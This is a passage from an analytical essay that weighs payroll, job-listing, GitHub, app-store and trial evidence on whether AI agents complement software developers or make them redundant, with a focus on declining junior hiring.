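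Payroll records come from companies that process wages for other employers. The largest in the United States, ADP, serves firms with more than 26 million workers, and its records show within weeks whom a firm paid and how much. They don't show what people trained to do, so a programming graduate who works at a café appears only as a café worker. The government's Quarterly Census of Employment and Wages covers almost all employees, and ADP Research says it can be used to check how well ADP's clients represent the country. But the census comes out more slowly and doesn't include occupations.

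Interviewers for the Current Population Survey, the main American household survey, ask people directly about their work. They would record the graduate as working in a café, or as having no occupation if she had never had a job. The sample is also too small to follow workers in their early twenties in particular occupations with any precision.

The government also surveys employers about hires and separations, but only about 7,000 to 8,000 businesses respond each month. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, points out that these businesses report totals for all their employees, so nobody can separate programmers from other staff. Unemployment insurance claims include an occupation, but they cover only people who have lost a job and qualify for benefits, which usually excludes new graduates.

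Online career profiles, such as those on LinkedIn, might show the graduate's degree and her lack of a programming job. Firms such as Revelio Labs collect millions of these profiles and use them to estimate each company's staff by role and seniority. The estimates depend on people having a profile and keeping it current, and someone who has just lost a job may delay updating theirs.

Employers advertise jobs before they hire anyone, so job advertisements can reveal a change in demand for workers early. But one advertisement may lead to several hires or none, and generative AI may lead employers to advertise more jobs that they have little intention of filling. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) gives this last problem as one reason to prefer payroll data.

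### Young workers in exposed occupations

Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen followed a fixed set of ADP's clients from January 2021 to June 2026. Together, the firms had between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees in any month. The economists ranked occupations by AI exposure, using ratings of how far language models could take over or speed up each occupation's tasks, and divided the ranking into five groups. Software developers are in the most exposed group.

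The sample showed no widespread job losses. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment grew by about 6% overall and by about 4% in the most exposed group of occupations. Among workers aged 22 to 25, though, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment of young workers in the two most exposed groups was therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the other three (0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81). Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

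About half of the 19% gap comes from growth in the less exposed occupations, so it doesn't mean that a fifth of young workers lost their jobs. The gap has widened from 15% in July 2025, by the same measure. Earlier versions of the study gave headline figures of 13% and then 16%, but they used a different method that adjusted for how each firm was doing overall.

The pattern by age is similar for software developers alone. A Stanford Digital Economy Lab dashboard, updated in October 2026, shows that since ChatGPT's release, employment has fallen a lot among developers aged 22 to 25, fallen modestly in the next-youngest groups, and grown in older groups. UA.News' *US developer job openings rise nearly 15% despite AI* quotes a 20% decline for early-career developers from Stanford's 2026 AI Index.

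The shortfall came from hiring, where a gap between the most and least exposed jobs opened after 2022. Since then, employers have been hiring fewer people and also losing fewer. Young people in the most exposed jobs became less likely to leave or be dismissed, and their rate fell at least as much as the rate for those in the least exposed jobs. One would expect the opposite if companies were dismissing juniors and giving their work to AI.

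This rules out an abrupt form of situation D. It fits C, in which companies stop hiring but keep the people they have. It also fits a gradual move from C to D as people leave and aren't replaced, at least for junior work, where the number of people has dropped. But B fits too, since Autor and Thompson's argument implies that automating routine coding would shut out beginners. Demand for senior staff distinguishes B from C, because a company with surplus senior engineers has no reason to look for more.

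Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared employment growth with Anthropic's data on whether Claude users delegate a task completely or work on it with the model. Employment growth among 22- to 25-year-olds was about 10 percentage points lower for each additional standard deviation of delegation in an occupation. Collaborative use had no such association, and among workers over 40 it was associated with slightly faster employment growth. This is the study's best evidence that AI itself affects employment, because interest rates have no obvious connection with how people use Claude. But employers may not divide work between AI and staff the way users divide it with a chatbot.

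Base pay has hardly changed, but the data omit bonuses and shares, which can be a large part of a senior programmer's pay. The figures are therefore weak evidence against B, which should make experienced staff more expensive.

### How solid is the gap?

Education is the most serious complication. In a version of the sample that goes back to 2018, employment growth for young workers was 17.9 percentage points lower in the occupations most exposed to AI than in the least exposed. Comparing occupations with similar shares of college graduates reduced the difference to 9.1 points. Adding controls for interest rates and remote work reduced it to 8.0 points, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

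That could mean that something other than AI has hurt young graduates, or that AI hurts them because of what they learned at college. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that language models are good at codified knowledge, such as that in textbooks and written procedures, and less good at what people learn through practice. If so, controlling for education removes part of AI's effect. But they found a similar gap in jobs that don't require a degree, which makes it harder to treat education as the whole explanation.

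Occupations more exposed to AI had already been diverging from less exposed ones before ChatGPT, particularly during the pandemic. By November 2022 the more exposed occupations had returned to roughly their earlier relative position, so the later decline took them below it. Still, a comparison that starts in 2022 begins at the end of an unusual period.

Firm-level controls matter because young people in exposed occupations tend to work at particular companies. If those companies had a few bad years, all their staff would suffer, and the data would show a gap between occupations that had nothing to do with AI. Comparing occupations within the same firm in the same month removes this problem. The economists' own summary, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), reports that such estimates still point the same way but have become more sensitive to how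 the analysis is set up. In a February 2026 update with their broadest controls, the declines became statistically significant only in 2024, and they thought factors other than AI probably caused the earlier declines.

The gap is also larger in the ADP sample than in national surveys. But it remains when technology firms and computer occupations are excluded, so pandemic over-hiring by technology companies can't be the whole cause.

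Other researchers have found the same age pattern but disagree about its cause. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) summarises several of their studies. Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger found that junior employment fell sharply at American firms that adopted AI, compared with firms that didn't. Humlum and Vestergaard found the age pattern in Denmark, but it was unrelated to whether firms encouraged staff to use AI. Lambert and Schindler attributed the decline in junior hiring to remote work, which makes beginners harder to train. But when Brynjolfsson and colleagues controlled for Lambert and Schindler's measure of remote work, the 17.9-point difference fell only to 15.2 points.

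The same summary covers work by the Budget Lab at Yale, which used the Current Population Survey and found little relationship in 2026 between AI exposure and changes in total employment. A follow-up that allowed for other differences between occupations gave the same result. *What is really happening to jobs?*, a brief from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR), reports a similar pattern for unemployment, which has risen since 2022 by 0.77 percentage points among the most exposed fifth of workers and by 0.85 points among the least exposed.

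These results don't contradict the payroll study. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up only about 7.4% of the ADP sample, and a little over half of them are in the two most exposed groups. An 11% fall in employment among about 4% of the workforce reduces total employment by less than half a percent, which a survey of all ages could easily miss. So the Budget Lab's finding is good evidence against mass replacement, but it doesn't rule out a decline limited to beginners.

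### Trouble that began before ChatGPT

If AI caused the decline, the decline shouldn't have started before AI was in use. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues, 2026) tests this using monthly unemployment insurance claims from January 2015 to October 2025. It estimates the risk of unemployment for 22 broad occupational groups in each state by dividing the number of claimants from each group by the number of people employed in it.

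That risk is normally 20 to 80% lower in highly exposed groups than in less exposed ones such as construction. The gap began to shrink in early 2022, months before ChatGPT, and disappeared in some quarters of 2023 to 2025. The risk for exposed workers rose and then levelled off while AI continued to spread.

Frank and colleagues found that the narrowing tracked interest rates. When they left rates out of the analysis, exposed occupations appeared to suffer a large setback after ChatGPT's release. When they included rates, AI exposure explained almost nothing more after the release. Anyone who treats November 2022 as the start of the AI era without accounting for the rate rises that began eight months earlier will therefore tend to find a large AI effect even if none exists.

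Unemployment claims exclude most new graduates, so the researchers also used 10.6 million LinkedIn profiles. The classes of 2021 and 2022 entered highly exposed jobs at lower rates than earlier classes, and again the gap appeared before ChatGPT's release. After the release, graduates whose courses overlapped more with what language models can do found jobs faster, and they earned more when they entered highly exposed jobs. This is hard to reconcile with AI replacing them, although the course syllabuses date from 2017 or earlier.

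This is strong evidence that AI did not start the decline, but weaker evidence about what has sustained it, since the gap in the payroll data kept widening through mid-2026, long after interest rates peaked. I think SIEPR takes the most sensible position, which is that other factors probably drove the fall in junior hiring around 2022, but a direct effect of AI becomes more plausible from 2024, when the models were better and more firms used them.

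If companies were dismissing programmers and replacing them with AI (situation D), unemployment claims from computer workers should have risen after 2022. Nationally they levelled off, but claims from computer and mathematical occupations rose in a few states, including California and Washington, where much of the software industry is. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also cite separate research with suggestive evidence of more layoffs among AI-exposed, college-educated workers in California. So some employers in these states may be in situation D. Situation C would not show up in these records, because workers whose employers keep them on don't claim benefits.

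### Few people move

In *Artificial Intelligence and Labor Market Reallocation* (2026), Federal Reserve Board economists Ahn and Carollo studied how workers move between jobs and unemployment. They combined the household and employer surveys with AI exposure scores and the share of job advertisements that list AI skills.

Workers in highly exposed jobs at firms that use AI lose their jobs less often than other workers. This difference is mostly a long-standing feature of skilled work rather than a sign of labour hoarding, and it hardly changed when language models arrived. Hiring did change. Unemployed people from these jobs became less likely to find work, and people employed in them became less likely to switch employers. Both declines were larger than in other groups.

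Two of their other findings fit different situations. Exposed workers began to change activities within the same job more often, as the bottleneck explanation behind situation B predicts. But AI exposure became less strongly associated with faster wage growth and longer hours. This fits C better, because under B we would expect employers to compete harder for these workers, and a company with too little work for its staff often cuts hours before it cuts jobs. Ahn and Carollo suggest that uncertainty about the economy and about what language models can do may be making firms reluctant to hire or fire. They also saw recent signs of recovery in hiring.

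A broader study, *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026), examined jobs gained and lost at American workplaces up to the first quarter of 2026. It found that industries more exposed to language models did no better or worse than others, either at existing firms or through the entry of new ones. This is what we would expect in situation A. But in the study's model, if AI's efficiency gains spread over seven years, hours of paid work dip by only a quarter of a percent before recovering, which is too little to see in such data. Esposito and Zhang say their result can't distinguish a slow effect from none.

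Their history of the computing era shows why the ADP study could mislead by following a fixed set of firms. From 1982 to 1998, new American firms added an average of 2.78 million jobs a year, while existing firms, including those that closed, lost nearly a million. Someone who followed only existing firms would have concluded that employment was shrinking during a long expansion. The ADP sample also leaves out new companies, so if young programmers have moved to start-ups, it would count them as missing. Brynjolfsson and colleagues got similar results when they let firms enter and leave the sample, but they caution that ADP's clients may not represent new businesses well.

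### Advertisements for senior developers

Software job listings began to recover at about the time Anthropic released its programming agent Claude Code, in late February 2025. By mid-2026, Indeed's American listings for software developers had risen by almost 15%, while listings for all jobs had fallen by 7%. In Britain, Fortune (2026) reported 14% more software listings than in January 2025 and about 10% fewer for all jobs.

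Software job postings were recovering from a very low level. The index in FRED's *Software Development Job Postings on Indeed in the United States* (2026), which sets February 2020 at 100, was about 71 in late February 2026. By the middle of the year it was still 27.5% below its pre-pandemic level. After falling to about 63, it had recovered roughly a quarter of its loss. US job listings across all occupations were 3.8% above their pre-pandemic level at the end of October, according to Business Today's *Banking jobs jump 52%, software jobs fall 12%*.

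Senior roles accounted for 71% of the increase in job advertisements between May 2025 and May 2026. Employers would not be advertising for more senior engineers if they were generally redundant, so this is the best evidence in the employment data against situation C for experienced staff. Together with the growing number of older developers on ADP payrolls, it favours B for seniors. However, an advertisement may only replace someone who left, and an older age group can grow because younger developers age into it.

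It is less clear that AI caused the recovery. Jobs with AI in the title, some of which are also counted among the senior roles, made up 37% of the increase. Many of the people hired for them will build AI products, so this hiring reflects a boom in AI investment and is weak evidence that AI makes ordinary programmers more valuable. Some recovery was also likely after three years of decline. Indeed's economists found that the occupations most exposed to AI generally fell the most between 2022 and 2026 and rebounded the most in the last year of that period, but a larger boom and bust in those occupations would produce the same pattern.

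The recovery has not reached every country. The software share of job advertisements has not risen in France or Germany. In India, software listings fell by 12.3% over three months in the spring of 2026, according to People Matters' *Software job postings fall 12.3% as AI reshapes tech hiring in India*, and Business Today reported another 12% fall in the autumn.

The content of the jobs has changed too. In *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand*, Wang, Wei and Wang (2026) used a language model to extract the tasks from 9.4 million American job advertisements posted between January 2021 and June 2025, and to identify which tasks generative AI could speed up substantially. They used the results to give each advertisement an exposure score. The average score had fallen, and they then worked out why.

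For example, if half of all advertisements are for programmers, with a score of 0.8, and half are for technicians, with a score of 0.2, the average is 0.5. If employers shift their hiring towards technicians and programmers' share drops to 40%, the average falls to 0.44. If programmers' share stays at half but employers change the programming jobs so that they score 0.7, the average falls to 0.45.

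From the third quarter of 2023 onwards, 52% of the decline came from employers moving their hiring to other jobs, 39.5% from changes within jobs, and the rest from the two together. Employers who remove tasks that AI can do but keep advertising the job are behaving as B predicts. A move away from exposed jobs could fit C or D, but it could also fit A, because a fall in technology hiring caused by interest rates would produce the same shift. The average score had already peaked in early 2022, before ChatGPT was released.

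The number of "software developers" can stay steady even when AI has automated a good deal of their former work, if people with that title now do different work.

### Firms that spend heavily on AI

Exposure scores describe occupations, so they can't distinguish a company that uses AI from one that doesn't. *A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs* (Kharazian, Simon and Stevens, 2026) uses payment records to make this distinction. The records come from Ramp, which provides corporate cards and pays bills for businesses, and they show when a firm starts paying AI suppliers. The economists linked the records for 21,559 American firms to staff numbers from Revelio's online profiles, covering January 2021 to February 2026.

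A firm counted as an adopter once it had spent at least $100 a month on AI for three months in a row. The third of adopters that spent the most per employee formed the high group, and the rest formed the low group. Over the two years after adoption, headcount in the high group was an estimated 10.2% higher than it would otherwise have been, and entry-level headcount an estimated 12% higher. There was no detectable change in the low group.

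This appears to contradict the decline in junior hiring, and it counts against situation D at these firms. But adopters were already larger, more technical and faster-growing before they bought AI. Kharazian and colleagues tried to account for this by comparing each adopter with firms in the same spending group that hadn't yet adopted AI but later did. That removes lasting differences between firms, but not differences in timing. A company that has just raised money or won a large contract may well start hiring and buy AI subscriptions in the same month.

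The spending measure may add to the problem because it divides AI spending in the first three months by the number of employees *before* adoption. Suppose two firms of ten people each buy a $20 monthly subscription for everyone. If one then hires five more people, its monthly bill rises to $300, or $30 per original employee, while the other stays at $20. Firms that are already expanding are therefore more likely to be classed as high spenders.

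The firms also spent little on AI. PYMNTS's *AI Adoption Fuels Hiring, Not Layoffs, New Data Shows* gives the average monthly spending per employee as $33.67 in the high group and $2.78 in the low group. At the higher rate, a firm with 100 employees would spend about $3,400 a month on AI and have about ten extra employees two years later. It seems more likely that growing firms buy AI than that such a small purchase led to ten new jobs. A company that pays for one or two subscriptions per person is also far from having agents do most of its programming, so the study can't show how that would affect its staff.

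### Asking employers

Payroll data don't show why firms hire or lay off workers, but firms can give their reasons in surveys. Ahn and Carollo note that firms in the New York Fed's surveys mostly preferred retraining to layoffs. Some had cut back hiring because of AI, and others wanted more workers with AI skills. In Census Bureau data that SIEPR cites, only 5% of firms reported any effect on employment, and as many reported gains as losses.

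Executives expect somewhat more in future. In a survey described by the Atlanta Fed (2026), they predicted that AI would raise productivity by 2.25% over three years and reduce headcount by 1.2%. If productivity means output per worker, output would grow by about 1%, so companies would take roughly half the gain as extra output and half as fewer staff. That is a modest version of B with limited demand, as in the example of the firm whose customers wanted only 100 features a year.

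Managers may underreport AI's effect on employment, because leaving a post empty doesn't feel like replacing anyone. Human resources executives cited by SIEPR said AI was more evident in merged roles and in hires their companies avoided than in layoffs.

### Layoffs attributed to AI

Announced layoffs give a very different impression. Companies cited AI as a reason for 87,714 of the job cuts they announced from January through May 2026, according to the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas (cited in Ellison, *Heavy AI Adopters Grew Headcount 10%. The Rest Saw Nothing*). That was 22% of all announced cuts, so the total was about 400,000.

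The number of layoffs attributed to AI depends on the reasons employers give, and they have incentives to blame AI. A chief executive who does so can sound modern and avoid admitting to over-hiring. Critics call this "AI washing". Fortune (2025) described technology companies as trying to signal to Wall Street that they were becoming more efficient. The investor Marc Andreessen, whom SIEPR cites among the sceptics, claims that companies are 75% overstaffed and are using AI as an excuse to cut jobs. That figure is hard to take literally, but if he is right that companies are overstaffed, many of these layoffs remove excess staff hired before AI could write useful code.

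Spending on AI can also cause layoffs even if AI does none of the work. Amazon cut about 30,000 corporate and technology jobs between October 2025 and January 2026, according to People Matters. If each job cost $200,000 a year, the company would save $6 billion annually, which it could spend on data centres whether or not software took over the work. SIEPR lists the wish to free up cash for AI investment among the main explanations for recent layoffs, along with over-hiring in the pandemic. A company that cuts staff to fund AI may produce less of whatever they used to make.

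As with layoffs in a slump, later rehiring is better evidence than the announcement. Big Technology's *Heavy AI Adoption Linked To More Hiring, Not Layoffs, New Data Shows* notes that Jack Dorsey, the chief executive of Block, gave AI as a reason for cutting 40% of the company's staff. To keep output the same, each remaining employee would have to produce two-thirds more. If Block manages that and doesn't rehire as its sales grow, it no longer needed the people it dismissed, though AI may not be the reason. If it advertises the same jobs again or sends the work to contractors, it still needed people to do that work.

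## Does more output per person show that staff have become redundant?

If Block maintains its output after its layoffs, its output per employee will be two-thirds higher. A company that dismisses nobody can report the same rise, but that rise is much harder to interpret. Output per employee is an average, while redundancy depends on the marginal product, which is how much output would fall if one employee left.

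Suppose two teams each have ten programmers with AI agents, and each team ships 200 changes a year. In the first team, the agents need constant direction, and one programmer can direct and check enough of them to ship 20 changes a year. The second team works for a bank that accepts only about four changes a week, to limit the risk of a failure. Five of its programmers could produce that many with their agents.

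| | First team | Second team |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Changes a year with ten programmers | 200 | 200 |
| Changes per programmer | 20 | 20 |
| Changes a year after five leave | 100 | 200 |
| Changes per remaining programmer | 20 | 40 |

An outsider can't tell the teams apart until people leave. Then output per programmer stays the same in the team that needed everyone and doubles in the team that was overstaffed. A rise in output per person is therefore better evidence of redundancy when it follows a staff cut and total output doesn't fall.

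Economists often approximate output as *Y* = *A* × *N*^*b*, where *N* is the number of staff, *A* is how productive they are, and *b* is how strongly output depends on *N*. The marginal product is then *b* times the average product, *Y*/*N*. If half the staff leave, output falls to 50% of its old level when *b* is 1, falls to 84% when *b* is 0.25, and doesn't fall when *b* is 0.

Suppose AI doubles output per programmer from 10 to 20, and *b* falls from 1 to 0.25 because the agents now do most of the work unaided. The marginal product then falls from 10 to 5, so an additional programmer adds half as much as before, even though productivity has doubled. An outsider can find *Y* and *N* in a company's accounts, but can estimate *b* only if the number of staff changes while everything else stays much the same.

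### Why a tenfold speed-up shrinks

Engineers sometimes report that AI has made them ten times faster, but that may be true only of their coding, not their whole job. If AI speeds up a share *p* of a *T*-hour project by a factor *s*, the project takes (1 − *p*)*T* + *pT*/*s* hours. Dividing *T* by that gives the overall speedup, 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*), which is Amdahl's law, the bottleneck formula introduced earlier.

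If AI speeds up 80% of a 100-hour project tenfold, those 80 hours become 8. The other 20 hours don't change, so the project takes 28 hours and the speed-up is about 3.6. If checking the AI's work adds ten hours, the project takes 38 hours and the speed-up falls to about 2.6. Even if AI did its part instantly and needed no checking, the other 20 hours would remain, so the speed-up can't exceed 5.

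The part of a project that AI doesn't speed up used to take 20 of 100 hours and now takes 20 of 28, or 71% of the time. The people who do it become more valuable if there are enough projects to keep them busy, because each of them can now finish 3.6 times as many. If there aren't, the company can finish the same projects with 28% of the staff. In both cases, output per person is 3.6 times as high and the work still stops if everybody leaves.

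### Counting code

The most accessible record of software output comes from GitHub, a Microsoft-owned platform where programmers store code and work on it together. A programmer saves a set of changes as a *commit*, then opens a *pull request* to propose adding them to a shared project. Somebody can then review the changes and merge them. Projects with users also publish finished versions of the software, called *releases*.

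In September 2026, more than 40% of GitHub's pull requests started with an AI agent, up from 17% in March, according to GitHub's annual Octoverse report as described in @IT's *「Pythonは今年も2位」 いま人とAIが“最も使える”言語とは* (2026). An independent tracker, Amplifying's *Agent Trends* (2026), found marks left by agents on only 21% of the public pull requests it sampled up to the end of October. The two counts don't necessarily conflict, because agents don't always leave a mark and GitHub can also see private projects.

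GitHub's own count of agent-started pull requests may also be too low. That count rose about sixfold in those six months, to 110 million a month. Together with the percentages, this implies that pull requests with no detected agent also grew by well over half. Some of these came from new users, but people are unlikely to have started writing so much more code without help.

*AI coding boom puts pressure on infrastructure as platforms expand capacity* (Kumari, 2026) reports 7.38 billion commits in September 2026, more than five times as many as a year earlier, and nearly four times as many merged pull requests. The amount of useful software almost certainly did not grow fivefold over the same period.

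Part of the explanation is that low-value contributions take almost no effort to make with AI. @IT's *AIは企業が使うOSSを救うのか、壊すのか* (2026) reports that GitHub has described a flood of "AI slop", contributions that are often quicker to redo than to repair, and compared it to a denial-of-service attack on human attention. GitHub has since let projects limit how many open pull requests an outside contributor can have at once, according to Help Net Security's *Open-source collaboration is growing worldwide and putting pressure on maintainers* (2026). An outside observer counting pull requests would record the flood as productivity, even though it takes up maintainers' time.

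Counting only merged pull requests should filter out low-quality work if someone independent decides what to merge. In September, 90% of pull requests involving agents were merged within two weeks, compared with about 86% of the others. In February, the rate for agents had been slightly lower than for the others. But about 55% of commits since June have gone to newly created projects, where the person who approves a change is probably often the one who asked an agent to make it.

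Measures become less reliable when people know they are being measured. *Developers Won't Work Without AI, and That's Starting to Worry Researchers* (VibecodedThis, 2026) reports that Amazon shut down an internal leaderboard of AI use after employees gamed it. Similarly, a company that rewards engineers for commits should expect more commits, even if the engineers don't get more work done.

### From code to software that people use

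The effect of AI looks smaller on measures further removed from typing code. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 GitHub developers who adopted AI tools between 2022 and 2026. They compared each adopter with a developer who was similarly active in the same week one year earlier, because many people who appear not to use AI today use it privately.

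The table gives the increase in output 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. Autocomplete tools suggest code as the developer types, and supervised agents write and edit whole files while the developer watches.

| Measure of output | Autocomplete | Supervised agents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lines of code changed | 228% | 741% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% |
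| Releases | 10% | 20% |

Developers with supervised agents became more than eight times as productive measured by lines of code, but 1.2 times as productive measured by releases. With all the tools combined, including agents that work unsupervised, commits rose by 180%, projects by 50% and releases by 30%.

Developers may adopt a new tool just when they are about to get busy, which would exaggerate its effect. To check, Demirer and colleagues applied the same method to two products without AI. They found no lasting increase in commits among subscribers to GitHub Pro, and a lasting increase of 23% among developers who began using Docker, a tool for packaging software. So timing can't explain most of the 109% increase with agents. However, the study measures output per developer, not per hour, so some of the increase may come from people working longer.

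Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains with a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. They estimate the *elasticity of substitution*, which measures how readily one input replaces another, at 0.25. Any value below 1 means that the two inputs are complements. If output at one stage is multiplied by *G* and human effort at the next stage doesn't change, the fitted model multiplies output at the next stage by

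(0.75 × *G*^−3 + 0.25)^(−1/3).

With unlimited code, *G* is infinite and the next stage grows by a factor of 1.59. Applying the formula five times, from lines of code to releases, gives a maximum gain of about 9% in releases. Autocomplete had already reached that maximum. Agents exceeded it, presumably because they also help with later stages. The maximum is much lower than Amdahl's law would suggest because the model leaves out the time that developers save on coding and surely spend on later stages.

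This is some of the better evidence that people are still the bottleneck, as in situation B, where AI complements staff. But the model assumes that an agent's output is worthless until a person has reviewed it, so it could not have shown that people were unnecessary. The number of releases is also a crude measure of output, because a team that releases a new version every month will still release twelve a year if each contains twice as many improvements.

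Downloads and ratings come closer to measuring value. The number of new iPhone apps rose from 30,000–50,000 a month before spring 2025 to about 100,000 in April 2026. New Android apps and Chrome extensions also increased, but less sharply. In all three stores, however, each month's releases got no more total use in their first three months than those of earlier months.

The share of new iPhone apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%. Some of the additional apps may still be useful. If the number of new apps doubles while the share with at least ten ratings falls from 21% to 14%, the number with at least ten ratings rises by a third. Many apps may also need longer than three months to attract users, and app stores don't include the software that companies write for themselves.

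### Papers, bugs and official statistics

Counts of research papers have the same weakness as counts of pull requests, because AI makes a passable manuscript easy to produce while expert reviewers' time remains scarce. Something similar has already happened with books. Demirer and colleagues cite research by Reimers and Waldfogel, who found that language models tripled the number of new books on Amazon between 2022 and 2025 while average quality declined.

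A count of fixed bugs can overstate what a team has achieved, even though each fix is useful, because a team whose AI writes more faulty code will have more faults to fix. Automated tools can also produce fixes in bulk. In one year, projects on GitHub merged more than 30 million pull requests from Dependabot, a program that updates outdated components. These updates are useful, but their number is a poor measure of how much programmers achieved. The number of failures that users experience would be more informative, though companies seldom publish it. Chan and colleagues suggest that AI companies look at defects in AI-generated research work alongside how much they rely on AI for important decisions.

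Official productivity statistics have nearly the opposite problem. They divide the value of output, adjusted for inflation, by hours worked, so an app that nobody buys adds nothing. This excludes slop, but also most free software. When a company writes software for its own use, there is no sale, so American statisticians value the software at what it cost to produce. If AI doubles what the company's programmers write, the recorded value rises only by what the company pays for the AI.

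These statistics also cover whole industries, which contain companies in all four situations. The economist Robert Solow remarked in 1987 that one could see the computer age everywhere except in the productivity statistics. The lack of a productivity gain in these statistics would be weak evidence that AI does little, and a jump would not show whether programmers had become more valuable or less.

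### Trials with and without AI

Controlled trials avoid many of these problems by comparing the same kind of work with and without AI. In the first half of 2025, METR recruited 16 experienced open-source developers, who listed tasks they wanted to do on their own projects. For each task, METR randomly decided whether they could use AI.

Participants in the trial took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. They had expected to be faster, and afterwards they still believed AI had saved them about 20% of their time. The trial covered 246 tasks, according to Domenic, a participant who worked on the JavaScript project jsdom. The trial is now mainly of historical interest as a measure of AI, but it is still a good reason to distrust people's estimates of their own speed.

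METR began a larger trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. The results, published in February (METR 2026), point to a speed-up. The returning developers took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new recruits took an estimated 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. By the bottleneck formula, AI would save 18% of the time if it sped up a fifth of the work tenfold and left the rest unchanged.

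METR considers these estimates unreliable and probably too low, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, although METR paid $50 an hour for work they had chosen themselves. It had paid $150 an hour in the first trial, so the lower pay may explain some of the refusals. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. One participant completed none of the tasks that had to be done without it.

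So the trial lost the people and tasks that AI probably helped most. Some developers also ran several agents at once, or did something else while an agent worked, which made their hours hard to record. METR is considering shorter and more intensive experiments, perhaps with higher pay, and trials that give everyone the same tasks.

Surveys are easier to run and produce much larger estimates. According to VibecodedThis, technical workers in an early 2026 METR survey estimated that AI made their work 1.6 to 2.1 times as valuable. They may be right, since the tools had improved, but the developers in the first trial were wrong even about whether AI was speeding them up or slowing them down.

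The refusals are good evidence that these developers find AI valuable, and so evidence against situation A, in which AI changes little. The refusals can't show whether the developers are still needed, because both trials removed the AI, and a test of redundancy has to remove the developers instead.

### When the AI disappears

Companies rarely remove their AI or their engineers as an experiment, but accidents and government actions sometimes remove one or the other. If the firm of ten programmers in the earlier example lost its AI, output would fall from 200 features to about 100 whether the programmers were the bottleneck (B) or mostly surplus (C). Removing the AI therefore shows how much it adds to output, but doesn't distinguish between those two situations.

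The best-measured case is Italy's ban on ChatGPT, which lasted from 1 April 2023 until late that month. In *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024) used a sample of more than 36,000 GitHub users to compare activity in Italy with activity in Austria, France and Spain, over four working days before the ban and four after it.

Italy's ChatGPT ban had no significant effect on overall output. But Italian users' daily chance of closing an issue (GitHub's term for a reported bug or other task) fell by nearly half a percentage point from its usual level of about 1.4%. Less experienced users became about 10% more likely to produce something in the first two working days of the ban, and project owners accepted more of their changes. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT's faulty answers had been slowing beginners down, though the tool may simply have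 distracted them.

The ban covered a weak system and only partly cut off access to AI. GitHub Copilot, Claude and Google's Bard remained available, and searches for tools to get around the ban jumped immediately. The result is a useful baseline for 2023, but it provides almost no evidence about the effect of losing the agents of 2026.

Anthropic released two much more capable models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on 9 June 2026. On 12 June the US Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using them, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, so Anthropic had to disable both models for every customer, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The department lifted the controls on 30 June (notice quoted in Willison 2026), and Anthropic redeployed Fable 5 worldwide the next day.

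Nobody appears to have published a measurement of how the withdrawal affected output, either at Anthropic or among its customers. A large effect on customers would have been surprising, because they had used the models for only three days (according to the dates in *The Law of Stop*, 2026) and all of Anthropic's other models still worked. Customers could mostly go back to the tools they had been using the week before.

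Anthropic itself might have learned more if its American employees kept their access, though the public statement doesn't say whether they did. The company would then have had two groups doing similar work for about twelve working days, one with its newest models and one without them. Comparing each group's output with its output before the order would have given a rough estimate of what those models added, but would not have shown what either group of employees contributed.

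Outages are more common but even less informative. In August 2026, several GitHub services went down for more than seven hours after traffic exceeded the capacity of a component in one of its data centres, according to Engadget's *GitHub says commits have doubled in the last four months*. The outage delayed both people and agents, and no estimate of the lost output seems to exist. When only an AI service fails, a developer can switch to another supplier, or do other work that afternoon and catch up the next day.

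### When the people disappear

Staff cuts are better evidence of redundancy than output per person, but other causes are hard to rule out. Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022 and, by his own account, had cut its staff from just under 8,000 to about 1,500 by the following April. The site kept running, though with some conspicuous failures. Coding agents did not exist yet, so a company can survive a very large cut without AI having replaced anyone. The same could be true of Block, and there seems to be no published estimate of how its cut affected the software it produces.

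Managers also choose whom to dismiss. If they choose well, they dismiss the people who add least to output, and the company loses less output than if it had dismissed the same number at random. A company that can manage without the 40% of staff it valued least may be unable to spare another 10%.

Evidence from key departures is biased in the other direction, because rivals recruit the people they expect to be most valuable. Someone may also leave because a project is already failing, in which case the departure didn't cause the failure. Unexpected deaths avoid both problems. In *Superstar Extinction* (2010), Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Jialan Wang studied 112 eminent life scientists who died while still active. Their co-authors' output, adjusted for quality, fell by a lasting 5 to 8%. This measures the effect of losing a key person before AI could do any of the work. No comparable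 study of AI companies seems to exist.

### What short removals miss

Both kinds of removal can mislead if they last only days or weeks. Developers design, code, test and respond to feedback in cycles, and *Beyond Code* (2025) warns that a brief observation period may overlook the broader effects of AI. Among the developers Demirer and colleagues studied, commits jumped immediately after adoption, while releases rose gradually over the following months. An interruption of less than three weeks could halve the amount of code written but hardly affect that month's releases, because the code for them was already finished.

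When a company dismisses staff, this delay usually hides part of the loss. The remaining engineers can postpone maintenance and work longer hours for a while, and they can still ask recently departed colleagues how things work. It may take a year or more before something breaks that none of the remaining staff understand, and until then the people who were dismissed look redundant.

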